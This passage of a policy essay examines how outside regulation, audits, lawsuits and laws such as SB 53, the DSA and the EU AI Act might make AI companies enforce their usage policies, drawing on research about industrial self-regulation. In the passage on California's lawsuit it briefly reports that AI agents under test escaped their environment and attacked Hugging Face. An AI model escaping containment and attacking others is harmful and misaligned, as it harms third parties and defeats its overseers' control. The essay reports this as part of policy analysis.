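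Requiring an auditor does not necessarily reduce emissions, though. To find out whether certification made members cleaner, researchers would have to repeat King and Lenox's comparison with emissions from before and after the change. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) gives some reason for caution. It studied firms in China certified under ISO standards, for which outside bodies issue certificates to firms with approved management systems. Although all the firms were certified, they chose how fully to comply, and they tended to comply more fully when their customers monitored them closely and they expected sanctions from those customers.

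The American nuclear industry seems to have done better. After the Three Mile Island accident, its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that it had fewer members than the chemical association, and that regulation limited competition between those members. The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

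The leading AI companies are also few, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. But they compete fiercely, and a company that bans a profitable customer may send that customer to a rival. Most countries have no AI regulator with powers like those of the nuclear commission, which could close a plant.

### Promises to police oneself

While Responsible Care was an industry's promise, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied promises by individual facilities. It followed American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to finding and correcting their own violations, and the study examined which of these sites followed through.

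Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to self-regulate when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through, which weakens the case that self-regulation will reform the worst firms.

Surveillance helped and threats did not, although both are forms of pressure. One difference is that surveillance continues after the promise. A manager who promises an internal audit to end a threat has what they wanted once the regulator accepts the promise, but one who expects regular inspections still has a reason to do the audit next year. Monitoring competitors helps too, because a firm that spends money on compliance doesn't want to be undercut by one that doesn't.

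Short and Toffel attribute the pattern partly to motivation. Some organisations want to comply because they think they should, and enforcement can strengthen or weaken that wish. Selection might also explain part of the pattern, since regulators tend to threaten facilities they suspect, and those facilities may already have been less willing or able to improve. Under either explanation, promises made under threat deserve less trust than voluntary ones.

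OpenAI made its February 2026 commitments to Canada two days after angry ministers had demanded concrete action. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that companies are less likely to keep commitments made under such pressure, and no regulator could monitor what OpenAI did next. The 2023 White House commitments were also subject to little surveillance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

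### The auditors of Gujarat

It matters who employs the people who check on a company. The best test of this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a court ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits from 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as companies do in most of the world. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and it could close a polluting plant or have its water and electricity cut off.

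In practice, plants could buy a favorable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a thorough audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the state regulator agreed to change the system for a random half of the plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The sample had 473 plants, and the experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010. For the plants in the reformed group, the experiment worked as follows:

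1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real samples and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
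4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---:|---:|
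| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that re-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading looks compliant but not suspiciously low. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did.

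The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the plant wasn't their employer, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors choosing the reformed system.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group, mostly because of lower water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution a good deal but stayed above the limit. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violators. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants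 in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Honest auditors helped because a regulator was ready to use what they found. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the water or electricity cut off at about one plant in ten. If nobody had acted on the reports, plants would have had little reason to care whether the reports were accurate.

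The reform made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but every auditor in the reformed group got them at the same time. The changes also depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the work, and re-checks may achieve little if plants can keep hiring the most lenient auditors. Any law requiring audits of AI companies will have to specify who chooses and pays the auditor.

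### Why more inspections did less

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment that the same researchers ran in Gujarat at the same time. The regulator doubled its inspection rate for a group of plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, even though this sounds like a stronger measure than changing an auditor's pay.

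The extra inspections were random, and most went to the wrong plants. When the regulator's staff chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the dirtiest ones ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about which plants were polluting most, so better monitoring would have helped it choose.

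Random checks are still useful, since random re-checks kept the auditors honest in the audit experiment. But an AI company that wants to stop as much misuse as possible should give its reviewers the most suspicious accounts first. If it doubled its reviewers and had them read random conversations, it would learn more about how common misuse is but probably stop very little of it.

Research on corporate crime more generally also favours combining measures. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a 2014 systematic review by Simpson and colleagues, pooled the results of the available studies. Single measures, such as a new law or a punishment, had weak or inconsistent effects. Using several together deterred crime most consistently, which fits the idea of an enforcement pyramid that runs from persuasion to severe sanctions. Many of the studies were not experiments, so this evidence is weaker than the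 results from Gujarat, but it covers far more kinds of offence.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference between a chemical plant and a chatbot is how easily compliance can be measured. Gujarat's dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people who sample the same chimney on the same day should get similar numbers. There is no such limit for questions about poison, which might come from a murderer, a novelist or a worried parent. Two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the user broke the rules. An AI company could therefore dispute an auditor's findings in good faith, and it would be hard to show when a company was doing so in bad faith.

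Chemicals were also one of the best-measured industries in a country with detailed reporting rules. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. They could track the same 246 chemicals for ten years because the law required every large facility to report them in the same way. AI companies choose their own figures and definitions, and OpenAI has rewritten its usage policy several times since 2022. Misuse changes even faster. If a company detects fewer scams this year than last, the scammers may have given up, or they may have found wording that its software doesn't recognise.

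A chemical firm also controls its own emissions, whereas an AI company is trying to control its customers, some of whom work hard to avoid being caught. Plants in Gujarat could cheat too, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters just for that day. But a banned fraudster can quickly open a new account under a false name, while a plant owner can't replace a factory so easily. Plenty of misuse may therefore remain on a chatbot even if its maker is trying hard to stop it. A fairer equivalent of King and Lenox's test would measure what companies do about the violations they have detected, or could have detected with reasonable effort.

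AI companies should be easier to audit than factories in one respect, because they log most of the use of their hosted products. Gujarat's auditors visited factories for about a day in each of three seasons and had no readings from the days between. The colleges that re-checked their work had to sample different smoke on a different day, whereas a second reviewer of a chat log reads the same text as the first. The reviewers may still disagree about the rule, but not about when the company flagged the conversation or closed the account.

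The auditor would have to work quickly, because OpenAI has a 30-day limit on keeping API traffic and deleted ChatGPT conversations. These records would usually still be available for a re-check after ten days, as in Gujarat, but most would be gone by the time of a yearly audit. Privacy is a harder problem than it was in Gujarat, because a random sample of chatbot conversations, unlike a sample of waste water, would reveal a lot about people's marriages and health. The auditor would still have to read at least some of the conversations to know whether the company had judged them correctly.

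## Responsive regulation and the escalation of pressure

America's nuclear operators could mostly rely on inspecting and persuading one another because a regulator had the power to close a plant. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) built a general theory around this mix of gentle methods and a severe sanction held in reserve. Ian Ayres is an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite is an Australian criminologist who had studied coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes.

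Regulators and academics had long argued about whether companies obey the law only when threatened or mostly because they are persuaded to. Ayres and Braithwaite thought both happen, often in the same company. They advised regulators to begin with persuasion, punish a company that doesn't cooperate, and return to persuasion once it does.

### Why persuasion comes first

Persuasion takes fewer resources than punishment. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes every offender will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also insults people who were already trying to comply, and firms that resent their inspectors teach each other how to exploit loopholes. When technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, regulators have to rely on persuasion anyway.

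But some firms will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These are one official's impressions, but they explain why a regulator might punish a few firms mainly to reassure the rest.

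### The enforcement pyramid

The regulator needs a series of sanctions, each harsher than the one before. For a field such as workplace safety, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest this order:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. a temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

They draw it as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom and very few should reach the top.

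A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Its base is self-regulation, where most usage policies are now. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, but the government approves them and can punish violations. If a government applied this to police referrals, OpenAI could still draft its own threshold but couldn't quietly change or ignore it. The third level is ordinary regulation, with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is regulation with automatic punishment.

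The middle levels matter because a regulator can't use an extreme sanction for a small offence. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, the station can safely ignore the regulator on minor matters.

The top level stops firms that don't respond to appeals or fines, and it gives every other firm a reason to settle early. Braithwaite and a colleague had studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", though they admit that the data couldn't show whether these agencies achieved more than others.

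A weak regulator can bluff for a while. British water pollution inspectors, whose cases led to tiny fines, talked up the humiliation of appearing in court. This kind of bluff works until a company with good lawyers decides to test it in court.

### The game between firm and regulator

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz had already explained why a self-interested firm might cooperate. He describes a factory that has to cut its air pollution. The factory can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. The table gives the firm's annual cost and the pollution removed each year, using figures Scholz based loosely on two Californian cases.

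| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Evading saves the firm $1 million whatever the regulator does, and being strict removes 25 more tons whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the regulator is strict, which costs the firm $3 million and removes 75 tons, although both would have preferred $2 million and 100 tons.

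If the firm and the regulator meet every year, the regulator can play tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, then is strict with any firm that evaded the previous year and flexible with the rest. A firm that evades this year and complies from next year on saves $1 million now. Next year the regulator is strict, so complying costs the firm $4 million instead of $2 million. Scholz assumes that a typical company values a dollar next year at about 80 cents today, which makes the extra $2 million worth $1.6 million. Evading once therefore leaves the firm $600,000 worse off.

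The result depends on how much the firm cares about the future. If *w* is today's value of a dollar next year, evading once pays only when $1 million is more than *w* × $2 million, which means *w* is below 0.5. With these payoffs, evading every year also pays only when *w* is below 0.5.

Forgiveness is essential to the strategy. A permanent blacklist would frighten honest firms, but the firms on it would have no reason to improve.

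### When enforcing pays

A similar calculation applies to an AI company deciding whether to enforce its usage policy. Suppose the company cares only about money. Enforcement costs *C* and brings a benefit *B*, such as fewer fraudulent accounts. Without enforcement, the company runs a chance *p* that outsiders expose a serious failure, which would cost it *L* in fines, damages and lost customers. If enforcement prevents that failure, the company will enforce when

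*C* < *B* + *p* × *L*.

Take an invented company that could run a good review team for $10 million a year, with a benefit to itself of $2 million.

| | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Benefit plus expected loss | Does it enforce? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $50 million | $7 million | No |
| Double the chance | 20% | $50 million | $12 million | Yes |
| Double the loss | 10% | $100 million | $12 million | Yes |
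| Double the loss, but courts impose it half as often | 5% | $100 million | $7 million | No |

In theory, doubling the chance of exposure works as well as doubling the penalty. A legislature can raise the penalty by changing a number in a statute, while finding more violations takes staff and access to records. But harsher penalties can backfire. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of police who won't arrest drunk drivers when prison is mandatory. And if the chance of exposure is only 1%, this company would hire its reviewers only if the loss exceeded $800 million.

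The condition overstates the incentive to enforce in one respect, because a company that enforces its rules can still suffer a scandal. Suppose the chance of a scandal is 20% for a careless company and 12% for a diligent one, and a scandal would cost either company $50 million. Enforcement then reduces the expected loss by only $4 million. Adding the $2 million benefit brings the total gain to $6 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of enforcement, so the company won't enforce.

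Now suppose the regulator is more lenient with diligent companies, so that they lose only $10 million. A diligent company's expected loss is then $1.2 million, compared with $10 million for a careless one. Enforcement is now worth $8.8 million, so the company hires the reviewers. This leniency changes the decision without raising the maximum penalty, but it requires a regulator that can tell which companies were diligent.

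Detecting misuse can also add to a company's losses. OpenAI's reviewers found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, and plaintiffs are now using that finding against the company in lawsuits. A company that had never looked would have been easier to defend in one respect, because nobody could show that it knew about the misuse. If courts punish companies only for failures they knew about, a company driven by costs has a reason not to look for misuse.

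A government could instead raise *B* by paying companies to enforce. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues that punishment is more useful to regulators than reward, because firms are likely to game rewards. For instance, an AI company paid for each banned account could simply ban more people.

### Objections to the theory

Tit-for-tat requires the regulator and the firm to meet regularly, but many regulators hardly ever see the firms they regulate. Scholz cites one inspector for every 1,515 sites at the American workplace safety agency, compared with one for every 63 at California's dairy division. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a profit-driven firm that the regulator meets only once, but they argue that it may still be worth trying for minor offences because punishing every such firm would cost too much.

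The leading AI companies are few enough that a regulator could meet with each one every month, but it would still struggle to know whether they had complied. Scholz treats that kind of uncertainty as a longer gap between rounds. If the regulator in the pollution example needed four years to discover what the firm had done, the value of a future dollar would fall from 80 cents to 41, and the firm would profit by evading.

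The theory may apply less well when the companies themselves enforce their policies against users. Warnings, limits, suspensions and bans make a reasonable pyramid, but a banned fraudster who returns under another name starts again at the bottom.

Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, doubt that firms respond to regulators as much as the theory assumes, because competition or industry culture may influence them more. Starting with advice also wastes time when a regulator already knows that a certain kind of firm ignores it. Braithwaite later accepted part of this criticism. He kept negotiation as the starting point but proposed deterrence for calculating firms and loss of licence for incompetent or irrational ones.

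Ayres and Braithwaite had good reason to be slow to label firms. Two of the bleakest nursing homes Braithwaite visited kept caring for residents who had run out of money, at a substantial loss to the owners. A regulator who classed those owners as purely greedy would have been wrong. Anthropic's motives for refusing the Pentagon's demands are just as hard to classify.

Threats can also damage goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite cite psychological research, much of it on children and students, in which obvious rewards or surveillance made people less motivated once the pressure stopped. They conclude that regulators should keep the severe sanction in the background and use no more pressure than they need. Baldwin and Black answer that "voluntary" compliance may be impossible under a constant threat, and that a regulator who has punished a firm can't easily become its friendly adviser again. *Consequences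 of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) suggests that the strategy is more likely to work if regulators can keep the law close to the moral views of the people they regulate. That should be easier for rules against child abuse material, which almost everybody condemns, than for rules on political campaigning.

Braithwaite has also limited his claim that a tough peak pushes regulation down towards persuasion. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), he accepts that violence at the top of a pyramid can be counterproductive. This matters more for policing than for fining a software company, but it means that a harsher peak isn't always better.

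Baldwin and Black add that a regulator may have to skip the lower levels when a mistake could be catastrophic. A friendly letter is a sensible response to a chatbot that writes campaign leaflets, but not to one that is helping someone make a biological weapon. They also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's complaint that basing the response on cooperation can be unfair, because a firm that causes great harm and apologises may be punished less than one that causes little harm and argues. Regulators could set a minimum penalty for serious harm, though they would then be less able to forgive firms that cooperate.

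There isn't much evidence on whether the whole strategy works. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations. They found little sign that the agency used tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found a little evidence that this changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. A gentler approach based on restorative justice, which focuses on repairing harm, seemed to improve attitudes but not behaviour. If regulators rarely use tit-for-tat, we can't learn much about how well it would work by studying what they do.

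Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) introduced a review of the international research and reported that nobody yet knew whether the approach works better on average than the alternatives. By contrast, the *Responsive regulation* page on Braithwaite's website lists studies as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence. That review found that several measures together deter crime best, which supports having several levels of sanction but doesn't show that persuasion should come first.

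### Capture and public-interest groups

Regulators who deal with the same firms repeatedly can learn to trust them, but can also become too friendly or start taking bribes. Agencies often rotate inspectors to prevent this, which also breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

Some sympathy for the firm is useful in a regulator. In Scholz's example, a regulator who cares a little about the factory's costs won't demand expensive equipment after the factory has found a better solution. But sympathy becomes dangerous if the regulator stays friendly when the factory cheats.

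Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party, a public-interest group such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. The group would have three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator sees
- to take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate
- to sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator does nothing

In a factory, a union's safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report and any later letters.

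The other two rights are of little use without the information. A group that sees only the final settlement can't tell whether the regulator showed good judgement or gave in. Equal access also helps keep the group honest, because its members and rival groups can check what its leaders agreed to. Lobbying also becomes more expensive for the firm. If five groups can each bring a case, and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, the firm has to pay six times what it would pay to win over the regulator alone.

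Critics cited by Baldwin and Black worry that such groups would become "shadow regulators", that people would dispute whom they represent, and that negotiations would stall. Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest version avoids some of these problems by giving one group a seat at each negotiation. But the firm then has only two parties to win over, so the protection depends heavily on rival groups being able to see the records and replace a group that has become too lenient.

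For AI companies, those records include private conversations. A children's charity shouldn't be able to read every flagged chat to check how OpenAI handled it. The charity could instead receive the date of each flag, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it, with names and messages removed, and an auditor could check a sample of the full records.

METR has had some of this access at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation and without a right to sue. In British Columbia, even the regulator, the privacy commissioner, lacks the information because OpenAI is asking a court to stop the commissioner's investigation.

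### Who holds the sanctions over AI companies

Governments have already used several levels of the pyramid against AI companies, but different people hold them.

| Level | Closest example so far |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Canadian ministers' meeting with OpenAI in February 2026 |
| Warning | Ofcom's January 2026 deadline for X to explain Grok's images |
| Civil fine | Possible for X in the EU, but the Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026 |
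| Criminal prosecution | French prosecutors promised an investigation of Grok's images |
| Suspension | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 |
| Permanent loss of licence | Most countries don't license chatbots, so there is nothing to revoke |

No single regulator could take a company through all these steps. Ofcom couldn't promise that Malaysia would unblock Grok if X improved, and Canadian ministers can't call off lawsuits in California. Baldwin and Black warn that when several regulators deal with one firm, the firm may not know which to listen to. That weakens tit-for-tat, because a company that cooperates with one regulator may still face punishment from another.

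The harshest sanctions, at the top of the pyramid, may also be unusable. Baldwin and Black give the example of a major utility, whose licence a regulator can hardly revoke when people depend on its service. Blocking ChatGPT would similarly punish hundreds of millions of people who had broken no rule. A regulator might do better to suspend one feature, such as image editing, or to stop the company from taking new customers until it fixes the problem.

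The United States government escalated quickly against Anthropic, but it did so to punish the company for keeping two of its rules. A severe sanction can discourage companies from enforcing their own policies if a government misuses it.

### Whether press exposure can replace a regulator

Bad publicity can hurt companies. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large corporations that had gone through scandals. Few reported serious damage to profits, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and the company's. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that bad publicity could serve as the punishment in tit-for-tat.

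Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, goes further and treats campaigners, investors, banks and the media as regulators of a kind. She imagines a celebrity chef who underpays restaurant staff. A labour regulator may be too small to audit all the books, but the workers can expose the chef and ask banks and customers to withdraw their support. Parker still wants the state to oversee the company's internal systems, so her proposal would add to regulation rather than replace it.

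The press has done a lot of this work with AI companies. Reuters' questions led Meta to delete its rules on romantic chats with children within two weeks, faster than most regulators could have opened an investigation. But reporters need a source or a visible failure, and they can't demand a company's logs. Baldwin and Black describe the same weakness in regulators that wait for complaints. The public detects problems for free, but what gets attention then depends on chance and short-term concerns, and the biggest risks may get none.

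Reporters also move on to other stories, whereas a regulator following a tit-for-tat strategy would go back to check that the company was still complying. Grok was again generating images that undressed people within eight months of the first article about the problem.

The press also cannot offer leniency in return for cooperation. Anthropic got an embarrassing headline for disclosing the gap in its biological weapons filters. The news site was right to publish the story, since readers had an interest in knowing. But a company has less reason to disclose a problem if it expects the same headline it would get for being caught.

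## Which outside mechanisms make a company's promise credible

A company's promise to enforce its rules is credible if the company would probably lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. That depends on who can detect a broken promise, who can punish it and how large the penalty is. It also depends on which promise it is. Besides usage policies, the largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test their models for catastrophic risks and what they will do about those risks. California now requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, but hardly any law requires a company to enforce its usage policy.

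### Laws against deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misleads its customers, even about something it never had to promise. For example, a company that advertises that it monitors for scams but doesn't may be deceiving people.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of sharing information it had told users they could keep private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken the order. Deception law can make a broken promise very expensive, but in this case the penalty came seven years after the order.

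The nearest precedent for usage policies is the FTC's September 2025 settlement with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. The FTC accused Aylo of deceiving users about its efforts to keep out child abuse material and sexual images shared without consent. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) objects that the settlement endangers prosecutions. The US Constitution limits government searches, but courts generally accept evidence that a company found by voluntarily scanning its own service. If the government orders the scan, a defendant can argue that the company was acting for the state and ask the court to exclude the evidence. The headline's prediction that accused offenders "will walk free" is too confident, since courts would first have to accept that argument. But governments should be careful about ordering searches that companies already do voluntarily.

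State attorneys general can seek penalties for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

California followed on 16 November with a suit about OpenAI's own models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI says it learned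 of the attack from Hugging Face. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem the spokesperson said every major lab has identified. Neither state has yet proved its case.

California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court might count each misled customer as a separate violation, so the maximum for misleading a million customers would be $2.5 billion.

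California Attorney General Bonta tried negotiating first. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that OpenAI had made concessions during talks about its restructuring, including that "safety will be prioritized". His office sued about a year later. The state had lost much of its leverage once OpenAI restructured.

An attorney general can demand internal records but may not get them quickly. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

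It is harder to hold a company to its usage policies than to its safety assurances. If a company writes that it "may" suspend an account, the statement is true even if it never suspends anyone.

### Article 14 of the Digital Services Act

European law covers usage policies more directly. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires online services to explain their restrictions and how they moderate content, and to tell users about significant changes. Services must also apply and enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

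"Diligent" could mean that a company must look for violations of all its rules, or only that it must be careful when it acts on a violation. Article 14 also requires companies to respect users' fundamental rights, which suggests it was meant to prevent arbitrary bans at least as much as missed violations. Under the narrower reading, a company that rarely enforces its rules would be at little risk of breaching the article.

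The European Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 14 of the Digital Services Act against a chatbot yet. In a related case in June 2025, it preliminarily found that the marketplace AliExpress had failed to properly enforce its penalties against traders who repeatedly posted illegal content, but it based that finding on the Act's separate duty to reduce risks. AliExpress also made binding commitments to improve its moderation, so the Act has changed how at least one company promises to enforce its rules.

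The main objection is that companies facing such fines will remove lawful material to be safe. Article 14 partly answers this because users can also invoke it to challenge an excessive ban. But a regulator is more likely to hear about a scandal than about excessive bans, even if a thousand novelists lose their accounts.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must not make materially misleading statements about their compliance, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

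The law requires a developer to publish any general restrictions on how people may use a model, but not to enforce them. The framework concerns risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the misuse that usage policies prohibit, including a threat to shoot up a school, falls outside that definition.

The first public allegation came within weeks. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that this triggered safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only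 if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed. OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it interpreted its own promise when it needed an answer, by clarifying the wording in the safety report it released with the model.

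The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap. California officials said it didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). To be reportable under the law, an incident mostly has to involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. So Bonta's November suit cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

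The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The invented company from the previous section would spend $10 million a year on reviewers and gain $2 million from them. Even if the state caught every violation, hiring the reviewers would pay off only if the company expected at least nine penalties a year, compared with one under the original cap.

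SB 53 is also weak at detecting violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Nearly the same outsiders prompted companies to act before the law existed.

Supporters see SB 53 as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for better laws and notes that it has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks, but not for leaving their compliance unchecked.

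### Laws that impose the duty directly

A legislature can also tell companies what to do, whatever they have promised.

The EU's AI Act puts developers of general-purpose models under outside supervision. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies but not to enforce each rule in them.

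The Act influenced companies before the Commission could fine anyone. In 2025 most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any company under its new powers yet. Critics say the Act's obligations could discourage companies from releasing models in Europe, which would hurt users who had done nothing wrong.

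The American Take It Down Act is much narrower. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims can report a platform to the agency for missing the 48-hour deadline to remove an intimate image. The duty also covers deepfakes, and a violation can cost a platform more than $50,000.

The law's great practical advantage is that it relies on the victim to detect violations, since she knows whether she consented and can see whether the image is still up. The law doesn't help with an image she never finds, or one that somebody makes with a chatbot and never shares. According to Newsroom America, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites either shortly before the removal duty began or the day after. There is no good public measure yet of how many images platforms remove in time.

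A 48-hour deadline also encourages platforms to remove content before checking whether a complaint is valid. X apparently did this in the 2024 audit, when it accepted copyright claims filed in the names of women who did not exist.

In Canada, a duty to notify the police of threats still appears to be only a proposal. The prospect of this duty has already had some effect, since OpenAI promised to strengthen its criteria for police referrals after ministers demanded action.

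A badly designed duty could produce far too many reports. Suppose a company pays $500 in staff time to report a user, and a $10 million fine if it fails to report someone who later attacks. It saves money by reporting anyone with more than a one in 20,000 chance of attacking, which could include nearly every user who writes something violent. With a fine of $100,000, the threshold is one in 200. Parliament could avoid some of the excess reports by fining companies for ignoring a published threshold rather than for failing to predict a crime. Police would still receive more private conversations than they do now, most of them from people who would never hurt anyone.

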